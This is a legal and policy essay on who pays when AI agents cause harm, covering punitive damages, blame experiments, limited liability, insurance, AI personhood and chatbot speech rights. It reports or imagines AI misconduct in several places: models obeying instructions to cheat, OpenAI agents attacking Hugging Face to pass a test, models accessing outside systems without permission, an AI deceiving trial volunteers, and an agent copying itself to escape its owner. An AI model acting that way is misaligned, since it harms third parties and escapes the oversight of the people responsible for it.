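The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company should not face punishment when the driver was mostly to blame. This is not convincing on its own, because a defendant responsible for a third of an accident can still have behaved terribly. Tesla has a better argument under Florida law, which allows punitive damages against a manufacturer only on clear and convincing evidence of a disregard for life comparable to manslaughter. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected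 punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, where Tesla says the evidence was materially the same.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the verdict against Tesla or at least cap the punitive damages, according to Electrek. This could weaken Florida's own claim for punitive damages against OpenAI and Altman. The state could argue that OpenAI's conduct was worse than Tesla's, but OpenAI's lawyers will probably quote the state's arguments for Tesla.

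### Delegating to avoid punishment

A company can influence how others divide the blame by choosing who, or what, carries out a decision. The economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested this in 2012 with students in Zurich, who played for real money in groups of four. One player could give everyone five points, or give nine each to herself and a second player and one each to the other two. She could also let the second player decide. Afterwards, one of the two players who could have received only one point could pay to reduce the others' earnings.

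When the second player made the unequal choice, he received most of the punishment, although the first player had delegated the decision to him and gained just as much. First players seem to have expected this, since about 17% delegated when nobody could punish them and 55% did when somebody could.

Delegating to a machine may protect people from blame even better than delegating to another person. In a 2022 laboratory experiment by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, people whose decisions led to harm avoided punishment more easily when they had delegated to a machine, even though a machine cannot share the blame in the way a person can. The result resembles the responsibility gap that philosophers describe, except that here someone had plainly chosen to delegate.

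People can also become less honest when they delegate a task to AI. In a 2025 Nature paper, Nils Köbis and colleagues reported 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw the roll of a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. When they reported the number themselves, about 95% were honest. When they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting it, about 75% were. When they only had to choose a goal for the machine, somewhere between accuracy and profit, they could get it to cheat without telling it to, and at most 16% stayed honest.

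Köbis and colleagues also found that human assistants often refused an instruction to cheat as much as possible, even though obeying would have earned them more, while language models usually obeyed. Warning the models against cheating in that specific task reduced their cheating but rarely eliminated it. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may refuse more often. The finding about goals depends less on the model, because it concerns what people are willing to request. It is a reason to ask executives what targets they set for an AI agent as well as what they told it to do. It does not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, since the study's participants could easily guess what a profit goal would lead to.

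### Blaming the machine and blaming the company

In 2021, Gabriel Lima and colleagues found in two studies with 3,559 people that participants wanted to punish automated systems even though they did not believe that doing so would deter anyone or give the victims justice. For companies, it matters more whether blaming the machine reduces the blame they receive.

The psychologist Minjoo Joo examined how people assign blame in three studies published in 2024, using scenarios based on real incidents. People who saw a more human-like mind in an AI system blamed it more, and giving the system details such as a name and a hobby had a similar effect. Participants who saw more mind in the system also blamed the company less when they had to divide a fixed amount of blame, but not when they rated each party separately.

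A jury that apportions fault has to divide a fixed total, so Joo's first method looks closer to a trial. But the jury in *Benavides* could not assign a percentage to Autopilot, because software is not a legal person. Jurors who mainly blame the software have to add its share to someone else's, and they will usually be told that the manufacturer is responsible for defects in the software. This may protect claimants from the effect Joo found. If AI systems became legal persons and juries could assign them a share of the fault, claimants could lose that protection.

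Companies can attract less blame by using software, even when nobody thinks the software has a mind. In eight studies published in 2022, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues described a company that discriminated against women in hiring. Participants were less outraged if an algorithm had made the decisions than if a person had, and less likely to find the company legally liable, mainly because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. This would matter if a case like *Mobley v. Workday* reached a jury, because jurors might look for prejudice even though the remaining federal claims in *Mobley* do not require it.

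With cars, the bias can go against the company. In three experiments published in 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues asked 5,352 people about accidents that were another driver's fault. Participants held the maker of a self-driving car more liable than either a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car in the same position. The self-driving car attracted their attention, so they thought more about what it could have done differently.

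In these experiments, AI seems to reduce the blame on companies when the wrong depends on a bad motive, which people doubt that software has. It may increase the blame when people can easily imagine the machine preventing the harm. The experiments therefore do not support a general rule that AI takes blame away from companies. They also mostly treat the company as a single target of blame, so they are a poor guide to whether the public would blame Altman, OpenAI or both.

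### Whether calling an AI system "rogue" shifts blame

California's lawyers and the FTC's chair both seem to think that describing AI as rogue or human-like can shift blame away from companies. No experiment appears to have tested the effect of the word "rogue" on its own, but two lines of research make one plausible.

In a 2010 study, Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky varied only the grammar of accident reports. People blamed a woman more, and wanted her to pay more, when they read that she had knocked something over than when they read that it had fallen. A similar change in wording affected judgments of a famous incident at the 2004 Super Bowl, even among people who watched the video. "OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face" and "OpenAI attacked Hugging Face" differ in much the same way.

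Ziv Epstein and colleagues studied language about AI directly in 2020, using a computer-generated portrait that had sold for $432,000. Describing the AI system as an agent instead of a tool moved responsibility away from the artist who had used it and towards the people who had built the technology. If the same shift happened when an AI system caused harm, calling the system a rogue agent might help a deployer such as Tallis and hurt a developer such as Orrin. It would help OpenAI less, because OpenAI was both developer and deployer.

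Calling an AI system "rogue" might even increase the company's blame, because the word suggests that the company lost control of something dangerous. Researchers could test this by giving people the same account of the Hugging Face attack with and without the word, and asking them to rate separately how much OpenAI, its executives and the agents are to blame.

### From questionnaires to juries

In most of these experiments, people read a short description and answered questions alone. Because the researchers varied one detail at random, they can show that it caused a difference in the answers, but not how large that difference would be in a trial, after weeks of evidence, arguments from lawyers on both sides and a judge's explanation of the law.

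Jurors also decide together, and discussion can change their decision. In 2000, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman reported a study of more than 3,000 people in about 500 mock juries. Discussion tended to raise the monetary awards. In 27% of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest any member had favoured beforehand. A survey that averages individual answers would not have shown this effect.

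The *Benavides* verdict only partly fits the experiments. Awad and colleagues found that people blame the machine less when the human has also made a mistake, and the jury did give McGee twice Tesla's share of the fault. But it also ordered Tesla to pay far more than the whole loss. The jurors had heard about Tesla's marketing, earlier crashes and its handling of data from the car, none of which would appear in a one-paragraph scenario about two drivers who both made a mistake.

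## Companies that cannot pay and AI systems without an owner

Tesla can afford the $243 million if the *Benavides* verdict stands. A company the size of Tallis could not pay even a small part of that, and even a large AI developer could cause more damage than the whole company is worth. In such cases, victims can go without most of the compensation they are owed even when a court correctly decides who is responsible.

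### Limited liability and the corporate veil

Limited liability protects a parent company as it does any other shareholder. Orrin could set up a subsidiary with $5 million, license its model to the subsidiary and have it run the agents. If the agents did $50 million of harm, the victims could take the subsidiary's $5 million, but they would need separate grounds for a claim against Orrin.

Courts sometimes disregard the corporate form and make the owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The claimant usually has to show that the owners ignored the company's separateness, for instance by mixing its money with their own, and that respecting it would allow a fraud or a similar injustice. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man owned ten companies with two taxis each, and each taxi carried only the $10,000 of insurance that New York required. One ran over a pedestrian. New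 York's highest court held that too little capital and minimal insurance were not enough to make the owner liable, and that raising the minimum was the legislature's job. California's courts give more weight to inadequate capital, but usually want other evidence too.

In 1991, Robert Thompson, a law professor, published a study of about 1,600 veil-piercing cases. Courts had pierced the veil in about 40% of them, but never to reach the shareholders of a publicly traded company.

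A parent company is also liable for its own actions. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable for pollution at a subsidiary's factory just because it controls the subsidiary, but is liable if it ran the factory. A developer that trained the model and supervised its subsidiary's agents from its own offices would be in a similar position to a parent that ran the factory, so having a subsidiary would give it little protection.

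The usual defence of limited liability is that people would not invest in a business they cannot supervise if they could lose their homes. This is a better reason for leaving a company's lenders unpaid, since they can charge more for the risk, than for leaving strangers such as the bakery unpaid. In 1991 Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making shareholders liable for a company's torts in proportion to their holdings. Collecting would be hard, since a large company may have millions of shareholders, many of them abroad.

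### Why a company underspends on safety

Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs an AI system with a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is

0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million.

The company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only

0.1% × $10 billion = $10 million.

Suppose also that a $30 million safety programme would halve the risk. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But it would save the company only $5 million, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

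| Company's value | Expected liability | Most it would pay to halve the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million |
| $60 billion | $60 million | $30 million |
| $100 billion or more | $100 million | $50 million |

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem". Because of it, strict liability can work worse than negligence. If the programme cost $8 million, the $10 billion company still would not buy it under strict liability, because it would cut the company's expected liability by only $5 million. Under negligence, the company would buy it, because doing so would count as reasonable care and remove the whole $10 million of expected liability. This assumes that courts can tell what reasonable care requires, which is doubtful for a new technology. If the programme cost $30 million, the company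 would not buy it under either rule.

The richest developers are better able to pay than the company in this example. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes a planned share sale that would bring in another $56 billion to $62.5 billion before costs. But Mowshowitz also counts roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing. If a disaster bankrupted a developer with such commitments, suppliers claiming for broken contracts could compete with the victims for what was left. Lenders with collateral would usually be paid before both.

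### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require AI companies to insure against the harm they might do. An insurer covering the whole $100 billion would charge at least the expected loss of $100 million. If it cut the premium by $50 million for a company that halved its risk, the $30 million programme would pay for itself. Insurance would then compensate victims and give the company a reason to be careful.

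Both benefits depend on the amount of cover. If the law required only $1 billion, victims of the $100 billion disaster would have about $11 billion to share instead of $10 billion. The taxi companies in *Walkovszky* had complied with a compulsory insurance law, but it required too little cover. The insurer must also be able to judge how safe the company is. If it charged careful and careless developers the same premium, insurance would compensate victims but remove much of the developers' remaining reason to be careful.

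AI is also difficult to insure because many losses may occur at once. Insurers rely on most customers not having accidents in the same year, but one flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims together.

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, all the operators contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. The Act also caps their total liability. A similar scheme for AI could give developers a reason to monitor one another, since each would pay for the others' disasters, but victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap.

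### What insurers and AI companies say

Insurers, however, have begun to exclude AI risk from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording that many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation "arising out of" generative AI. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risk. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November the exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders had not checked their cover.

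General liability policies commonly cover defamation, so without these exclusions Tallis's insurer might have paid damages for the false report. Tallis owes the same amount either way, but with the exclusions the bakery can collect only from Tallis's own assets.

Coverage is less clear when AI played only a small part. Courts in many states read "arising out of" broadly, so an insurer might refuse to pay because a clerk had used a chatbot to tidy up a false report he wrote himself. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes over coverage. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that policies that do not mention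 AI can cause disputes too.

Some insurers see a business opportunity in AI liability. Cowbell announced a separate liability policy for smaller US businesses that use AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Such a policy could help with a claim the size of the bakery's, but it would not be enough for a $100 billion disaster.

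Anthropic warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for harm from AI in the registration statement for its share sale, which it first filed publicly on 26 October 2026 and amended in November (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

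Companies have a legal reason to list every serious risk in such a document, because investors can sue over omissions, so the warning is poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about the limits of insurance, because it is consistent with what insurers are doing and Anthropic has already had one loss that its insurance did not fully cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that this loss was a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. He adds that Anthropic has promised to indemnify some other parties without any upper limit, which would increase the claims on its money after a disaster.

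If private insurers will not sell liability insurance for an AI activity, a law requiring it would amount to a ban on that activity unless the government stepped in. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers excluded terrorism from their policies, so Congress required them to offer terrorism cover and promised to share large losses. The same approach could work for AI, but developers would have less reason to be careful unless the government charged them according to their risk.

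### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would make companies pay before a catastrophe, while they still have money. In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, he proposed punitive damages when an AI system causes modest harm in a way that reveals a risk of far worse harm. In one of his examples, a system running a drug trial has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. The injured patients could sue for their own losses, and the court would add a sum for the much larger disaster the same failure might have caused.

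In the $10 billion company's case, the law needs to make up the difference between expected harm and expected liability, which is $90 million. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. The punitive award should then be

$90 million ÷ 10% = $900 million.

The company can pay that award, and the prospect of paying it would give the company a reason to buy the safety programme that it otherwise lacks. If the chance of a near miss were only 0.5%, the award would have to be $18 billion, which is more than the company is worth. In this example, the method works fully only if near misses are at least nine times as common as catastrophes. It doesn't help with a system that behaves well until it causes a disaster.

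The size of the award would also depend on the 0.1% estimate, which is as uncertain here as in a negligence case. US constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If the patients' losses were $10 million, a $900 million award would be 90 times as much. In 2007 the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. Weil would allow these awards without proof of malice or recklessness, so many states would have to change their law.

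Awards this large would give companies a strong reason to hide incidents. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in its registration statement that four of its models had got into outside organisations' systems without permission during security tests. One of them gained administrator access and viewed somebody's personal information. Weil's proposal needs courts to hear about near misses like these, so it would also need a duty to report them and severe penalties for concealment.

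### Companies without members

These proposals assume there is a company to pay. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that US law may already allow a company that software controls and no human owns. He relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of business whose owners are called members. The founder forms an LLC and adopts an operating agreement that requires the LLC to do whatever a certain program decides. The founder then puts money into the LLC and resigns as its only member. In theory, this leaves the program in control of a legal person that can own property and sign contracts.

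An ordinary Delaware corporation would not work, because its directors must be human. An LLC is doubtful too, because many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, and critics of Bayern think a founder cannot avoid this by writing a different rule into its operating agreement. Two LLCs that owned each other might satisfy the requirement to have a member, though a court could regard that as a sham.

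Victims could sue Bayern's LLC and take its money, but that money would come from the founder, whom they might have been able to sue anyway. A founder who put $10,000 and a dangerous program into an LLC and then resigned could still be liable for carelessly launching the program, but would no longer be running it, so the arrangement mainly shields the founder from liability. The founder might also be hard to find. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that many states do not make LLCs disclose their owners.

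### Personhood for the AI system itself

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering whether to make the most advanced robots "electronic persons" in law, responsible for making good any damage they cause. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected that year that people would use electronic persons to avoid liability, and that an AI system could violate someone's rights without anyone being able to hold it to account.

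They compared this to the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to stabilise the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing banks and traders hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued the member governments, but the English courts held that the debts belonged to the council, which was a separate legal person.

The objection is very strong when the AI system has no assets. It is weaker when the system must hold a large fund or insurance policy before it can operate, because victims could then collect from the fund or the insurer. But a legislature could require the developer or deployer to hold the same fund or policy without making the software a person. Personhood then adds nothing for the victims and may take away their claim against the company.

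The bans on AI personhood in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee block the Parliament's idea. North Dakota's does so by excluding AI from the state's general definition of a person. These bans remove one possible way to avoid liability but do not provide anyone to pay victims. They probably do not stop Bayern's arrangement either, because the legal person in it is the LLC. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would come closer to stopping it by barring AI systems from serving as a company's directors, officers or managers.

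### A-corps

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. They want to make it possible to tell which AI system did something and who is behind it. In their example, a man lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection.

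Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, and an AI system would need the certificate, or a limited permission derived from it, to act in the A-corp's name. One copy of the assistant might be allowed to view network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. Banks and other businesses could check the permission before dealing with the agent, and investigators could later trace it back to the A-corp. A public register would list the owners, and a sale of the A-corp would take effect only once the register recorded it.

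Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to make AI systems themselves respond to the law. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue its goals. If a court can take these from its A-corp, the system has a reason to avoid doing harm and to keep agents with different goals from controlling the A-corp. This works only if the system's goals last longer than a lawsuit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test within days, so a judgment two years later could not have taken anything they still needed.

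A public register would help victims who do not know whom to sue, but it would not ensure that the person they find can pay. Arbel and colleagues would keep limited liability for the owners, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. They rely on courts to pierce the veil where an A-corp has too little capital, and would consider unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary. Courts have rarely pierced the veil for thin capital alone, so they would have to become much more willing to do so.

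An A-corp could even leave the bakery worse off. Tallis's agent is currently a legal instrument, so the email is Tallis's own. Arbel and colleagues would treat an act under an A-corp's certificate as the A-corp's alone. If the people behind Tallis ran the agent through an A-corp with $20,000, the bakery could collect that sum. To get more, it would have to prove that those people were themselves careless or persuade a court to pierce the corporate veil. A minimum capital or insurance requirement, based on what the agent can do, would largely fix this.

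### Agents nobody owns

Registers and certificates may not cover an agent whose owner has lost control of it or never wanted to be found. P. A. Lopez, founder of the AI Rights Institute, imagines an agent called Lucy that sets up a cryptocurrency wallet only it can use and copies itself to a rented server. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026), he notes that California knew whom to sue in the Hugging Face case because the agents belonged to OpenAI. He knows of no documented agent like Lucy but thinks existing technology would allow one.

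Lucy would no longer have an owner, but somebody launched it. US law generally makes the keeper of a tiger liable for injuries the animal causes after escaping, and courts or legislators could apply a similar rule to people who let a dangerous agent escape. The developer might also be liable if it carelessly released a model that was likely to escape. A company renting out the server would have a weaker connection to the harm, at least until someone warned it about Lucy.

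None of this helps if Lucy began on an unknown teenager's laptop with a model that anyone can download. Making Lucy a legal person would not help much either, because a court cannot easily seize a cryptocurrency wallet without the key. Hosting companies could at least shut down the copies they found.

Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau is a better model for compensation. It uses money from motor insurers to pay people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. AI developers could pay into a similar fund. Unlike the other responses to ownerless agents, the fund would provide compensation even if nobody discovered who launched the agent. But it would not deter that person, and careful developers would be paying for harm caused by careless people nobody could trace.

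## Corporate constitutional rights and AI output as company speech

A company that can afford to pay for harm caused by its AI system may still have a constitutional defence. The US First Amendment prevents the government from restricting freedom of speech, and it protects companies as well as people. If a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, a court may be unable to make the company pay for the resulting harm. Critics object that this would give companies a person's rights without a person's responsibilities.

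### How corporations acquired constitutional rights

The Constitution does not mention corporations, so judges have had to decide which of its protections cover them. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868 mainly to protect people freed from slavery, forbids states to deny any "person" the equal protection of the laws. In the most famous early case on whether this clause covers corporations, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), a railway argued that California taxed its property unfairly. Before the lawyers began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite told them that the justices did not want to hear argument on that question because they all thought the clause did cover corporations. The Supreme Court then decided for the railway on a narrower point about who could assess its fences. The court reporter included Waite's remark in the summary printed above the decision, which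 has no legal force, but later courts cited the case as though it had settled the question.

Corporations first won a right to spend money on political campaigns in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Massachusetts had made it a crime for companies to spend money on referendums that did not materially affect their business, and several companies wanted to campaign against a new income tax. The Court struck the law down five to four. Justice Lewis Powell asked whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment exists to protect, and thought it was a mistake to ask whether corporations have the same speech rights as people. He reasoned that an argument about taxes can inform voters whoever pays for it. The decision rested largely on the public's interest in hearing the speech, which is also the basis of the main argument AI companies now make.

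### What *Citizens United* decided

Corporations had been legal persons for centuries before *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), and *Bellotti* had already protected their political speech. Many Americans mistakenly believe that *Citizens United* declared corporations to be people. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on cable television during the 2008 primaries. Federal law made it a crime for a corporation to pay for such a broadcast from its general funds shortly before an election.

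Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five of the nine justices, reasoned that the government may not restrict political speech because of who the speaker is. He described corporations as "associations of citizens", who keep their protection when they organise in that form. The law did let a corporation speak through a separate political committee, but Kennedy thought this was a poor substitute because it involved paperwork and the committee was a different association. He also worried that if Congress could silence corporations for being corporations, it could silence those that own newspapers. Preventing corruption could justify some limits, but he thought that spending a candidate does not control does not corrupt the candidate. The Court left in place the ban on corporations giving money directly to federal candidates, and eight justices upheld the rules that make political advertisers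 disclose who they are.

Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting for four justices, called corporate personhood a useful legal fiction. He wrote that corporations have "no consciences, no beliefs, no feelings, no thoughts, no desires". They cannot vote or run for office, foreigners may control them, and their interests may conflict with those of voters. He also argued that the government may consider who is speaking, since courts already allow special limits on the speech of students, prisoners and soldiers.

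Stevens also asked who is speaking when a business corporation runs a political advertisement. It is presumably not the customers or employees, and hardly the shareholders, who usually have no say in the advertisement and may disagree with it. The directors and officers decide to run it, but they are supposed to use the company's money for the company's purposes, not to air their own opinions. Kennedy's account fits a group like Citizens United, whose supporters gave money because they shared its politics, much better than it fits a company in which pension funds hold most of the shares. His other argument, that voters should be free to see the film, does not depend on who the members are.

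*Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) extended religious protection to some companies under a statute, so Congress could reverse it. The owners of Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, objected on religious grounds to paying for certain contraceptives through their employees' health insurance. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act protects a "person's" exercise of religion, and "person" in federal statutes generally includes corporations. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that protecting a family-owned company's religious freedom protects the family's.

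### Three theories of the corporation

Each of these judges was relying on some idea of what a corporation is. Legal theorists usually distinguish three such ideas.

| Theory | Which rights follow | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Grant: the state creates the corporation | Those the state chooses to give it | The corporation, to whatever extent the state decides |
| Association: the corporation is its members acting together | Those its members already have | The members who did wrong |
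| Entity: the corporation is real and distinct from both | Possibly some of its own, if there is a separate argument for them | The corporation itself, and perhaps its members too |

Chief Justice John Marshall used the grant theory in 1819, when he described a corporation as "an artificial being" with only the properties its charter gives it. Stevens's dissent is close to this view. Kennedy and Alito relied on the association theory. The entity theory fits the view of philosophers such as French, List and Pettit that companies can be to blame, and it best explains why a company can be fined for a crime.

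The theories leave more open about a corporation's rights and duties than they seem to. Early judges used the grant theory to argue that a corporation could not commit a crime, since no charter gave it the power to, but a modern reformer could use the same theory to justify any liability a legislature likes. The philosopher John Dewey observed in 1926 that lawyers had used each theory to support opposite conclusions, and he recommended looking at the practical consequences of giving a corporation a particular right or duty. It is also possible to accept the entity theory without accepting corporate speech rights. List and Pettit think a company can be guilty but should have only those rights that serve human interests.

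### Whether rights and duties must match

The law has never given corporations a person's rights and duties as a package, though it may seem fair that a company with the rights should also have the duties, including for what its AI systems do. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court held that a corporation has some protection against unreasonable searches but no privilege against self-incrimination, so it must hand over documents that prove its guilt. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate her. These rules help anyone investigating an AI company. OpenAI, for example, could not refuse to produce its records of the agents' written reasoning on the ground that they might incriminate it.

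Criminal liability did not depend on speech rights either. The Supreme Court upheld the railway's conviction in *New York Central* in 1909, two years after Congress banned corporate contributions to federal candidates and almost seventy years before *Bellotti*. Rights and criminal liability do not always go together for human beings, either. A small child has a right to free speech but cannot commit a crime, and a tourist can go to prison in Florida but cannot vote there.

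Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg made a better version of the complaint in her *Hobby Lobby* dissent. She asked why the separation between a company and its owners, which gives them limited liability, should hold only when it helps them. When Hobby Lobby's owners wanted a religious exemption, the Court considered the beliefs of the family behind the company. If the company had gone bankrupt, the same family could have kept their savings because the law treats the company as a separate person.

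Ginsburg was right that this treatment is lopsided, but legislatures can address it. Limited liability comes from ordinary statutes, so a state could withdraw it from companies that run dangerous AI agents, or require those companies to hold insurance. The Constitution would be an obstacle only if the law penalised speech, and neither measure does.

### Why a company would call a chatbot's output speech

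The First Amendment limits what a court can order a speaker to pay, even in a lawsuit between private parties, because the court is using the state's power. The Supreme Court established this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), after an Alabama jury awarded an official $500,000 over factual errors in a newspaper advertisement. Tone, who works for the free speech organisation FIRE, argues in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (2026) that the danger of self-censorship is greater for AI developers than for newspapers. Unlike a newspaper, a developer cannot check every sentence before it is published, so it may stop its chatbot from discussing whole subjects. Tone cites one tracker's count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

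His main precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. Two people needed liver transplants after picking and eating mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had led them to think were safe, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable. The court reasoned that product liability covers injuries caused by a book as a physical object, but not those caused by its ideas, and that the publisher had no duty to check whether the ideas were accurate. Courts have used similar reasoning to reject claims that Dungeons & Dragons, an Ozzy Osbourne song and a Netflix series caused suicides.

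A company could make three arguments that the First Amendment covers a chatbot's output: the chatbot has rights as a speaker, the company speaks through it, or users have a right to receive what it writes. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* describes AI companies as claiming rights for a "nonhuman speaker". But Character Technologies, the first company to test the defence in a major case, relied on its users' rights. It argued in its motion to dismiss that liability would violate the rights of millions of people to "engage in and receive protected speech", according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

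### The ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

That motion responded to a lawsuit Megan Garcia had filed over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had spent months talking to Character.AI chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the motion on 21 May 2025 (*Order*, 2025).

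Conway accepted half of the company's argument, ruling that it could assert its users' right to receive speech. A defendant cannot usually rely on other people's rights, but courts make exceptions for businesses when their customers' rights are at stake. She compared Character Technologies to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge an Oklahoma law against selling beer to young men. In a footnote, she added that the chatbot itself is not a "person" and has no constitutional rights.

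But Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The company had compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music. She said the company had not explained how the two were similar, or shown why words that a language model strings together also communicate ideas.

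Conway found more help in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. Barrett thought that a platform expresses itself when it writes an algorithm to remove posts supporting a certain position. She was less sure about a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which ones are hateful, because it is doubtful that any human has chosen a message. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case.

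The ruling also allowed Garcia to bring product liability claims over the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not over the ideas in the chatbots' conversations. This division is hard to apply because her son came to harm through those conversations. In the Netflix case, the family also tried to base its claim on the design of an algorithm, and the judge answered that without the content there would be no claim. Design arguments are more convincing when the design would be dangerous whatever the chatbot discussed, as when a company lets a 14-year-old use a product meant for adults. They are less convincing when the alleged defect is a failure to filter out a particular sentence, because that is nearly the same as a claim over the sentence itself.

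FIRE objected that Conway had ignored the developer's own interests, which is a little unfair, since the defendants had built their argument on users' rights. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that developers make expressive decisions when they train a model, which makes the model a "product and transmitter" of their expression. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief on the other side, arguing that a model's output lacks human intent and expressive purpose. It argued that the First Amendment should not protect such output, just as copyright law does not protect work without a human author.

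TLPC's argument about intent is weaker against users who claim a right to read a chatbot's output than against developers who claim the output as their own speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post, even though the foreign governments that sent it had no First Amendment rights. The precedent is not exact, because somebody had written the propaganda. Still, a person who asks a chatbot to explain the case for a tax cut has much the same interest in the answer as the voters in *Bellotti* had in the companies' advertisements. If Florida banned chatbots from criticising its governor, it would be absurd for a court to say that no speech was involved.

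Conway did not rule out changing her mind once she had evidence about how the chatbots worked. She also did not decide whether Character Technologies had its own speech rights, or whether Garcia could still win if the output was speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal at that stage. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on these questions, and other judges are free to disagree with her. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts her scepticism with the Georgia court's approach in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in the same month as Conway's ruling.

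### The Florida State University shooting suit

The next test may be a suit by Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. She sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026 for negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, she alleges that Phoenix Ikner, the student charged with the murders, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. She argues that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone when the police might need to investigate.

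Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends OpenAI on the facts, arguing that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously reveal a murderous purpose. One disputed answer was that a mass shooting attracts more media attention if it involves several children. A criminologist would not be sued for saying the same in a newspaper interview.

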